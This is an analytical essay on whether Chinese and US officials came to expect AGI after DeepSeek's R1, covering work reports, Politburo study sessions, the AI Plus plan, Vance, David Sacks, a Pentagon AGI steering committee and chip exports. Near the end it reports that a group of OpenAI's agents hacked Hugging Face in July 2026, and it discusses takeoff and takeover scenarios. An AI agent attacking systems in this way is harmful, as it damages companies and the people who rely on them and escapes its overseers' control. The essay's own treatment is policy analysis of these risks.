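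Li Qiang presented the finished work report on March 5. In it the government promised to continue the AI Plus initiative, a program for using AI across the economy that was already in the 2024 report. The new language was about adoption. The official English text commits the government to "support the extensive application of large-scale AI models" and lists connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, robots and manufacturing equipment. The passage doesn't mention AGI. Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the drafting group, explained AI Plus as a way of raising productivity in industry, farming and services, according to China Policy. He also said that global markets were reassessing Chinese assets, so the drafters had noticed the excitement. A year later the work report extended AI Plus to AI agents, again with an emphasis on commercial use, according to Xinhua's *China to create new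 forms of smart economy* (2026).

### The reaction in Washington

*DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on Monday, January 27, erasing nearly $600 billion of its value. The market as a whole lost about $1 trillion. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, companies would need fewer expensive chips. This was a belief about costs, and someone who became convinced that day that AGI was close and would take enormous data centers to build would have had reason to buy Nvidia.

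President Trump told Republican members of Congress in Miami that evening that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He added that it could be good news, because American companies might get the same result without "spending billions and billions", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). Days earlier he had announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Meyer (2025) thought the administration had been as surprised as the investors. Trump's remarks were about competition and price rather than anything specific to AI.

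Critics of the American export controls on chips said that DeepSeek had matched o1 despite them, and that the controls may even have helped by forcing its engineers to make do with less. Several members of Congress instead wanted tighter restrictions. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on competition with China, asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell in China. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off nearly all American cooperation with China on AI.

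R1 was poor evidence that the controls had failed. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington did not ban its sale to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally. Liang's complaint about chip bans suggests that they hurt the company. Kahn also argued at the time that DeepSeek might threaten the controls less than many assumed. A better argument that the controls had failed came later, when the leaked minutes of 2026 quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That would point to weak enforcement rather than a mistaken policy.

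A member of Congress could take either side without any view on AGI, because the argument required only that AI matters to national power and that China was closer than expected.

### Did Beijing come to believe in AGI?

DeepSeek's success may have convinced Chinese leaders that AGI was real and within their reach. Alternatively, it may have convinced them only that cheap, open models would spread quickly through the economy, while US leaders concluded only that China was close behind.

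In the spring of 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute over whether China was "AGI-pilled" as a debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. The term meant being convinced that AI able to surpass people in essentially every relevant kind of thinking would probably arrive within years rather than decades.

The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that DeepSeek "changed the game" and cites Liang's meetings with Li and Xi. The meeting with Li came too early to count as a response, and the one with Xi is ambiguous. The Believer also points to a February 2025 *People's Daily* article by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong" and called it a commanding height in the competition between great powers. This is closer to a statement about AGI than anything in the work report. But Gao signed it personally, and he heads a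 state-backed laboratory that stands to gain if officials agree with him.

The Believer's other main argument is about money. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI over five years, at an event that every major economic ministry attended. A state bank is unlikely to have assembled a program of that size in the few days between R1's release and the end of the month. The Skeptic adds that the money would also go to robots, low-flying aircraft, new materials and biological manufacturing, and that state banks prefer safe technologies to risky ones.

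The Skeptic's case rests on what officials emphasized. Liang may have hoped the premier would support AGI, but the premier's work report focused on phones and cars. Hardware companies got the best seats at Xi's symposium. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. The Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy meant to calm Americans, which is hard to disprove.

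They also disagree about regulation. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a license to release it to the public, and the Skeptic argues that a government in a race would not hold back its own companies. The Believer replies that officials could believe in AGI and still be cautious, since nobody fears a technology they consider impossible. Chinese AI rules at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI observed in DigiChina. The delay is therefore evidence that officials cared about controlling information. Although it was a real sacrifice, which would normally make it good evidence, it reveals very little about whether they expected AGI.

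ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but conceded that DeepSeek had given the Believer some momentum. That seems right, although the work report deserves less weight than the Skeptic gives it. It is an annual list of economic tasks, and a premier who privately expected AGI by 2030 would probably still have filled it with cars and factories. Stronger evidence for the Skeptic is that the government kept its policy of spreading AI through the economy after DeepSeek's success and sought to do so faster. Kristy Loke, who is skeptical that China is racing to AGI, wrote in DigiChina after the Politburo's April study session that DeepSeek had not led to a change of strategy.

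The spread of DeepSeek's models through the Chinese economy also fits the view that leaders saw a technology worth spreading. Businesses and government offices rushed to connect the models to their internal systems, and manufacturers added them to products, even air conditioners. Much of this was a fad, as ChinaTalk later concluded, but it gave officials a visible reason, unrelated to AGI, to favor cheap, open models.

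The clearest change of mind in the debate came from Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist. He had called believers in AGI delusional in early 2024, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". His remark shows at least that R1 could shift someone's view of AGI itself. No Chinese leader publicly said anything comparable in those months.

### Who is ahead, and whether AGI is coming

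Zhu's change of mind was unusual because most of the reaction in both countries concerned who was ahead. In December 2024, a hypothetical American official might have expected AGI in 2030 and thought that Chinese companies were two years behind. After R1, the official might have cut the estimated gap to six months and still expected AGI in 2030. The official would have learned something important about China without changing any view of how soon AGI would come or how dangerous it would be. Likewise, a Chinese official who had never thought about AGI could have concluded that Chinese engineers were as good as American ones without starting to think about AGI.

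A smaller gap can affect beliefs about how decisive AGI would be, but the direction of the effect isn't obvious. A lead that a follower can erase in six months may seem less valuable, or it may seem more urgent to use. Trump's and Li's public statements in those weeks don't show which conclusion either drew, or whether they considered the question.

R1 gave some evidence about how soon AGI might arrive. It showed that a simple reward for correct answers could produce large gains in reasoning, at little extra cost once a strong base model existed. Researchers elsewhere were soon trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and code. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes one of them as saying that R1 had "kick-started a revolution". But o1 had already demonstrated such gains in September 2024, so officials who followed the field closely should have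 revised their forecasts then. Officials who first heard of reasoning models because of DeepSeek got the news about AGI and the news about China together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two afterward.

Chinese leaders may also have changed their view of American intentions. That spring, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described in DigiChina a growing sense in Beijing that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. Leaders who believed this would have reason to worry about chips and self-reliance even if they doubted the Americans would succeed.

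## The Politburo study session of April 2025 and the AI Plus plan

On April 25, 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Politburo held a study session on AI. It had held only one before, in October 2018. Xi chaired both and state media published a readout of each, so analysts can compare what he wanted officials to hear before and after ChatGPT and DeepSeek appeared.

A study session lasts about two hours, most of it usually taken up by an outside expert's lecture. According to ChinaTalk, party officials choose the lecturer and help shape the text to fit Xi's priorities. A professor who spoke in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and lecturers can have as many as three rehearsals. Xi's staff therefore know well in advance what the Politburo will hear. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the first AI readout, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says the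 meetings' other purposes include signaling to lower officials and building consensus among leaders.

If the 2025 session also took about three months to prepare, planning began around the time of R1's release. ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session, and it is probably right, although the three-month estimate depends on one lecturer's experience. The choice of topic shows that Xi gave AI a high priority, but not that he expected AGI. The Politburo also studied blockchain in 2019, though Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) points out that no other subject in science and technology had received two sessions.

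Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that provincial leaders quickly declared their support for Xi's message. These declarations look like *biaotai*, public statements of loyalty to the leadership, so they add almost no evidence beyond the readout itself.

### The lecturer

The lecturer in 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition and has increasingly worked on robots and industrial automation. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Helen Toner of CSET called Zheng an "old-school" researcher from outside the areas that were then booming. She took his selection as a further sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in language models or AGI.

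Her inference is reasonable because officials had other candidates. Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, also comes from computer vision and openly works toward AGI. A lecture by Zhu would have been important evidence of an AGI agenda, so the choice of Zheng is slight evidence against one.

It should count only a little, because Zheng's interests extend well beyond factories. ChinaTalk reports that since at least 2016 he has described three great challenges for AI: making machines that learn without teachers, that perceive and understand the world as people do, and that have self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behavior. The last is more ambitious than many definitions of AGI. He has also asked scientists not to exaggerate or belittle AI's progress.

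ChinaTalk finds it significant that both of the Politburo's AI lecturers have talked about danger, and likens them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent AI scientists who warn of catastrophe. The comparison seems overstated. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, co-authored a paper on the security risks of AGI, but it appeared in 2021, so it cannot explain why officials chose him. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology has caused disasters before, but someone worried only about unemployment or surveillance might say the same.

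### What changed between 2018 and 2025

Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) opens with Xi's main instructions, which are that China should rely on itself, direct AI strongly toward applications and develop it in an orderly way. To do this, it should use the "new whole-nation system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*), under which the state concentrates resources on technologies it considers important. Kristy Loke argued in DigiChina that this system, though its name can suggest a crash program, combines strong state support with an acceptance that markets, not officials, produce the breakthroughs. Xi's call in the speech for an innovation system led by enterprises supports her reading.

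Xi was unusually specific about what China lacked for self-reliance. He told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, the basic programs AI systems run on, and to build a complete set of both that China controls. He also acknowledged that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, in a sentence that is missing from CSET's translation but appears in the Chinese text published by Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on Chinese politics. Bishop read the passage as bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, which makes competing chips.

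| | October 2018 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | "Transformative and disruptive" breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems; scientists to enter a "no man's land" | Breakthroughs in theories, methods and tools | Kept, in plainer language |
| Applications | Long lists covering industry, schools, medicine, elder care, cities and policing | In the headline; mainly industry and scientific research | More prominent, but with fewer examples |
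| Chips | Not named; China to hold "core technologies" in its own hands | High-end chips and foundational software named | Added |
| Safety | Analyze and prevent "potential risks"; write laws and ethical rules | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Expanded |
| AGI | Not named | Not named | None |

Xi had already devoted much of his 2018 speech to applications, including housing and domestic service, although the 2025 headline can make that focus look new. The clearer additions in 2025 were chips, more detail on risk, and a closing paragraph on international cooperation, in which Xi offered to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

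Neither readout names AGI. Toner observed that the 2025 text also omits language models, generative AI, reasoning models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Chinese officials cared about language models at the time, since they were licensing chatbots and installing DeepSeek's models in their own offices. The omission of AGI therefore does not show that Xi's staff had dismissed it.

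On the other hand, the 2018 readout did mention deep learning, the main technique behind modern AI, so these texts are not always so abstract. The Politburo had also used *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, so Xi's staff had an approved phrase and chose not to use it. This is slight evidence that Xi wanted officials to concentrate on something other than AGI.

### Adoption instead of AGI?

Loke went further in DigiChina, writing that China believes it can win its competition with the United States through adoption rather than a race to an "elusive" AGI. She linked the session to a principle Xi introduced in 2020, which she interpreted as putting economic value at the center of science policy. That principle would explain why, after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing worked on reforming markets and widening access to data and computing power instead of backing a few AGI champions.

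Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, made much the same argument to American readers. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University had asked a panel in Washington why AI had not already destabilized relations, since Xi would find even a slender American lead almost intolerable if he believed the leading American companies' predictions. Rinehart answered that Chinese leaders were racing instead to put AI to use throughout the economy. He cited the readout and ChinaTalk's account of China's annual legislative meetings in 2024, where most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal, whereas some had wanted an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier.

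The readout is good evidence that China puts adoption before AGI, if that means officials devote more effort and attention to adoption. It is poor evidence that they doubt AGI is coming, because they could prioritize adoption and still expect AGI. Krejsa's puzzle is better evidence of doubt, because leaders who expected a rival to gain lasting control over them would probably do something drastic. Even so, Xi might have given much the same instructions if he believed the American forecasts and had concluded that chips were the bottleneck.

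The Jamestown Foundation argues that China need not choose between adoption and AGI, because adoption earns money and political legitimacy, frontier research gives China technology of its own, and each helps the other. It describes the session as the culmination of a seven-year evolution and a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal. A country can pursue both, but the comparison with 2018 does not show steady movement toward AGI. Xi's language about research was more adventurous in 2018, when he wanted disruptive breakthroughs in unexplored territory. By 2025 he was asking for breakthroughs in fairly ordinary terms and had moved applications into the headline.

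Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute was more cautious in DigiChina. She noted that Xi wanted AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. American AI executives use the same phrase for leaps in what models can do, and a *People's Daily* article that March had applied it both to the boundaries of human wisdom and to the upgrading of traditional industries. Costigan inferred that Chinese policymakers would tolerate and even promote AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Her view fits the readout better than Jamestown's or the idea that Beijing has rejected AGI, but it rests on a phrase that could refer only to laboratories using AI to discover new materials.

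### The passage on risk

Specialists also disagreed about how worried Xi had become. He said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. He wanted faster work on laws and ethical rules, and on systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected new regulation soon. In the same DigiChina forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that Chinese leaders had not previously called AI's risks "unprecedented". They added that such documents normally give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph.

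Wagner and Zhou nevertheless thought Xi had amplified existing policy rather than redirected it. The aim of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" was already in the 2018 readout. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and a February 2025 revision of China's national emergency plan contained similar mechanisms for monitoring and response. Xi did not specify a danger, so "emergency" might mean a model escaping control, a wave of forged videos or an attack on the power grid. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the most extreme risks.

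ChinaTalk found a closer parallel to Xi's wording in documents that the new China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at a summit in Paris two months earlier. One of the association's more ambitious aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. If Xi's staff borrowed from that work, they may have had such systems in mind. The resemblance could also come from the disaster-management vocabulary that Chinese officials use for floods and epidemics. ChinaTalk cautioned that the association seemed mainly a forum for dealing with foreigners, and that a 2024 promise of a safety supervision system had so far produced nothing substantial.

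The case that Xi borrowed the phrase "international public good" is weaker. Singer linked it to a 2024 statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice, but the scientists were describing AI *safety* as a public good, meaning that everyone benefits when any country reduces risks that cross borders. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a paragraph about sharing technology with developing countries. ChinaTalk makes this distinction and suspects that the offer was partly a way to win customers and allies for Chinese AI. The phrase is therefore not evidence that Xi shared the scientists' fears.

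### The AI Plus plan

The government's largest policy step after the session was a detailed plan for the AI Plus initiative. The State Council (2025) completed the plan, formally called "Opinions", on August 21, 2025, and published it five days later. It sets three dated goals, which Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) and SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+”Action Plan* summarize:

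| Date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents; AI deeply integrated into six areas |
| 2030 | More than 90% adoption; the "intelligent economy" becomes a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China enters a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

The six areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government, and international cooperation. The targets are imprecise because they don't specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or products. Devices and agents also share a single figure, so sales of new phones and cars could account for much of it.

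Jamestown argues that the plan "codified AGI-linked targets" and made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernization. It cites the plan's support for agents, large scientific models and "AI-native" companies, which organize their work around AI from the start. But none of the passages it quotes from the plan contains *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and "AGI-linked" and "applied AGI" are Jamestown's own labels. Companies could also meet the adoption targets with models that already existed in 2025.

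Jamestown makes a better argument from the plan's opening, where Party drafters predict a revolutionary leap in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, the relations of production are the arrangements by which people own, work and share what they produce, and a deep change in them marks a new period of history. The drafters would be unlikely to write this about an ordinary industrial technology. They evidently expected AI to change society profoundly, but people said similar things about steam power and electricity, so the language does not show that they expected AGI.

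The plan's text mainly supports the adoption reading. All three of its dates concern how widely people use AI and its effect on the economy. If the government had made AGI a national target, it might have set a date for a certain level of capability, as it has for space missions. The plan does leave room for more ambitious research. According to CSET's summary, the State Council text supports several different paths in AI, along with more data, computing power and talent, and an open-source ecosystem. This research might lead to AGI, or only to cheaper models that need fewer American chips.

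Later documents extended the plan in the same direction. A follow-up plan for industry, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes AI Plus as a continuation of the strategy China set out in 2017.

### Has the Politburo studied AI again?

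State media have reported no other Politburo study session on AI since April 2025. In the *People's Daily* website's list of sessions up to April 2026, the closest topics were the governance of online content, in November 2025, and "future industries", in January 2026. Yu Xiaohui of a state telecommunications research institute lectured at the January session, and the readout, as translated by CSIS, emphasizes steady progress and China's comparative advantages. Li Qiang held a study session on AI in February 2026, but for the State Council. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that he wanted progress on innovation, industrial growth and application together.

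Epoch Times' *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026) reports that state media covered the 25th session, in April 2026, and the 27th, in July, but never the 26th. The newspaper is hostile to the Chinese government, but the gap in the numbering is real. The missing session could have been about AI or almost anything else. The *People's Daily* list also skips an earlier session, the 13th, from the spring of 2024.

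On July 30, 2026, the Politburo held a meeting on the economy and its 27th study session, on defense. At the meeting, it called for deeper implementation of AI Plus and a better system for governing AI, according to a Harbin broadcaster's summary. At the study session, Xi told the armed forces to make more use of unmanned and intelligent technology and to build an "intelligentized" military system step by step, according to Xinhua's readout.

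### How soon, how decisive and how dangerous

Neither the 2025 readout nor the AI Plus plan gives a date for AGI. But the plan's goal of having agents in wide use by 2027 implies that officials expected them to become reliable within about two years. That was fairly optimistic for August 2025, though an agent that books travel or processes invoices is far from AGI. The plan's later dates, 2030 and 2035, may reflect politics as much as technology. China's 2017 plan had already set 2030 as the deadline for leading the world in AI, and 2035 is the party's general target date for basic modernization. A ten-year schedule of rising adoption is somewhat more consistent with the government expecting AI to spread gradually than with it expecting AGI by 2030.

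The evidence on how decisive Chinese leaders expected AI to be depends partly on translation. Jamestown quotes Xi as wanting to "seize the decisive opportunity", but the Chinese phrase, 占领先机, has no word for "decisive". Sinocism translates it as seizing the initiative. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina that Chinese leaders probably saw an "existential threat" in falling behind on AI, and he summed up their position as "game on for AI supremacy". The urgency about chips is consistent with his interpretation, which may be correct, but American export controls would have caused the same urgency in a government that wanted chips only for industry and weapons. In 2018 Xi had already said that AI was affecting the structure of international politics and would help China gain the initiative in global competition. He clearly thought AI mattered to national power in both years, but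 there is no sign in 2025 of a new belief that the first country to reach AGI would permanently dominate the others.

Xi's view of the danger changed more visibly. He used stronger language than in 2018 and asked for specific systems to deal with emergencies, which a leader unconcerned about AI would have had little reason to do. The session is reasonable evidence that Beijing grew more concerned about AI's dangers, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, 17 months earlier. It is much less certain how far Beijing came to share the fears of AGI researchers, because Xi named no particular danger.

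## How the US government has described advanced AI since 2025

American expectations also changed, in different directions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Since then, his advisers have called AGI overhyped, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for it, and Trump has renamed AI "super intelligence" and called fear of it a hoax.

### Vance in Paris

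On February 11, 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek's success shook the stock market, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. He promised that companies would build the most powerful AI systems in the United States, with American chips. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

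Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings", and that industry leaders who worried about replacing workers missed the point. He probably did not mean this as a forecast, though taken literally it rules out AGI, which could replace many people. He was reassuring American workers and trying to talk European governments out of regulating American companies, and he would have had the same reasons to do both if he privately expected AGI by 2030.

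The vice president's speech in Paris is better evidence of how dangerous the administration thought AI was. In 2023 the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In his speech, the vice president treated safety as the wrong subject, while a new Chinese association was circulating documents in Paris about early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks.

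### The AI Action Plan

The administration talked constantly about a race with China, but its officials did not define winning as reaching AGI first. David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on his podcast that he would define winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software. That definition is about market share, and a country could meet it without anyone building AGI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which quoted him in June 2025, instead described the contest as one to beat China to "superhuman intelligence".

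The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) follows Sacks's definition. It compares the AI race to the space race and defines the winner as whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", and so sets global standards and gains broad economic and military benefits. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Sacks signed it, along with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser.

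America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that the bottleneck in benefiting from AI is not necessarily a shortage of models or tools but "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organizations. It calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. A month later, China's State Council published the AI Plus plan, which set percentage targets for the use of smart devices and agents. The American plan set no such targets, but both governments were concerned about getting businesses to use existing AI.

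Trump's preface to America's AI Action Plan mentions breakthroughs that could "reshape the global balance of power", and the introduction predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Like the Marxist language at the start of China's AI Plus plan, these passages forecast profound social change without implying machines equal to people. The American plan also says that AI will complement workers, not replace them.

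The plan was less dismissive of AI's dangers than Vance had been. It acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a research program on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. The plan also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

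Biden's 2024 memorandum had also called for tests of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. The plan's list of risks leaves this out. Officials who took recursive self-improvement seriously would have had good reason to keep it, so the omission suggests that Trump's officials did not take it seriously. The evidence is modest, though, because CAISI could run such a test without an instruction in the plan.

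### Sacks on the failed forecasts

The clearest statement of a senior White House adviser's beliefs about AGI is an essay that David Sacks posted on X on August 9, 2025 (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Two days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which many people found less impressive than they had expected. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", Sacks wrote in the essay, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full. He said the pessimists had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence".

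Sacks listed observations that did not fit predictions of an AI takeoff. The leading models were clustering around similar scores. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible once one of them had achieved a takeoff. Models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one model becoming best at everything. People still had to set the models' goals, prompt them heavily and check their work. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he acknowledged that the situation could change.

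Sacks's evidence bears mainly on how decisive AGI would be. If five American companies stay within a few months of one another, none is likely to gain lasting control over the rest, and the same reasoning might apply to countries. The evidence is less relevant to how soon AGI will come, because five companies can approach it at the same pace. It shows that no takeoff had happened by August 2025, but it is weak evidence against a later one. Most of the people Sacks was criticizing expected the leader to pull away only after AI could do most AI research itself. AI could not yet do that, so they too would have predicted close competition at that stage.

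Sacks's post on X is one of the weaker American signals, and he had political reasons to ridicule people who wanted regulation. But he had signed the administration's main AI plan a few weeks earlier, and his view explains much of what the plan left out. He still held that view in January 2026, when he warned that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

### Congress tells the Pentagon to plan for AGI

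Congress also addressed AGI in legislation. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Department of Defense. The annual defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, included such a committee under a different name (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

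The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service. The law orders the committee to prepare a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist today, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and how to defend against their use of it, and consider how commanders could override an AI system. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with an unclassified part for the public.

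DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) put AGI in its headline even though the committee's name no longer contained it. The renaming may have been cosmetic, since the committee's duties still refer to AGI four times. The law doesn't define AGI or give a date by which it might arrive, but it calls for forecasts over "multiple time horizons".

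A law is the most authoritative kind of American signal, so this one is better evidence of the US government's views than anything Sacks posted. It shows that Congress thought AGI plausible enough to plan for, but not that most members expected it soon. A legislator who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at one in twenty could still want the Pentagon to hold a few meetings a year on it, because planning takes little effort and a military surprise could do serious harm. The committee expires at the end of 2027, and the section provides no money.

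### The H200 decision

Ten days before the defense act became law, Trump announced that his administration would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 is much less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips but still highly capable. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told *The New York Times* that the decision was "nuts" and "China's leaders can't believe their luck", as quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

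Officials would decide on licenses case by case. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and sellers had to check their buyers to keep the chips from military users. The US government would also take 25% of the price, which some commentators consider illegal. By late February 2026 no chips had been delivered, because American security reviews were still under way and China had not finished its own import rules.

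Sullivan and Tal Feldman had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that January that the right policy depends largely on whether AI progress accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If it accelerates, they thought, rivals will struggle to copy the leader's technology, so Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings accepts this framing but reaches the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence were only a few years away and required chips that only American companies could supply, delaying China by those few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is not close, controls mostly shift the world's largest chip market from Nvidia to Huawei.

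The disagreement can be written as a rough inequality. Controls are worth keeping if

p × e × V > C

where p is the probability that superintelligence arrives while the controls are in force, e is the chance that they would then make the difference, V is the value of getting there first and C is the cost of the lost sales. Take some invented figures, with C equal to 1, V equal to 100 and e equal to 0.5. Controls are then worthwhile whenever p exceeds 2%. If China can get around most of the controls and e is only 0.05, p has to exceed 20%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be truly decisive can therefore support strict controls while considering it unlikely to come soon. A defender of the sales needs to believe that it is very unlikely, that being first is worth less than Sullivan supposes, or that the controls leak.

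Brookings makes the first and third arguments. It states that AI scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power, seemed to have "hit a wall", but the events of 2026 soon made that claim out of date. Its argument about leaks has held up better. It points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba had built very capable models despite the controls, and that Zhipu had matched American coding ability with a model that relied entirely on Chinese chips.

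The article also cites Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who attributes the export controls of October 2022 to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". Miller traces this conclusion to scaling laws. If he is right, Biden's officials already expected rapid AI progress before ChatGPT appeared, though not necessarily AGI.

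Trump's decision to allow the chip sales is some of the best evidence that his administration did not expect superintelligence to arrive within five years and be decisive. A government that expected both would rarely sell its rival the chips to build it. If such a government would approve the sales one time in ten and any other government half the time, an analyst who initially put a 30% probability on the administration holding both beliefs would drop to about 8%. The estimate applies only to the two beliefs together, since officials who expected superintelligence soon but thought that everyone would have it within months might also sell. Trump also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to approve the sales. He wanted a trade deal with Beijing, and Sacks's definition of winning favors keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

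The decision also contradicted the administration's plan, which five months earlier had described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". The plan had called for new ways to locate exported chips and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The cap on quantities suggests that the December decision was partly a compromise between opposing sides in the White House.

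### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

In 2026 the debate shifted from chips to the speed of development. By August, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was pressing for federal oversight of frontier models. Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

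On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports his two main reasons. One was "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which is the beginning of recursive self-improvement. The other was a cyberattack in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

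Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, considered the risks overblown.

Measurements published that November supported Amodei's first reason. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. OpenAI reported that its agents, working unaided, completed about 46% of the research tasks they were assigned in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures are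 hard to reconcile with a stall in AI progress, though they do not amount to an intelligence explosion. They also weaken Sacks's 2025 argument, which relied on there being no sign that AI was speeding up its own development.

A request to slow down threatens the companies' revenue, which most company forecasts do not. Technology stocks slipped the following Monday at the prospect of less construction. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as an accusation, but the leaders' willingness to risk their revenue is a fair argument for taking them seriously.

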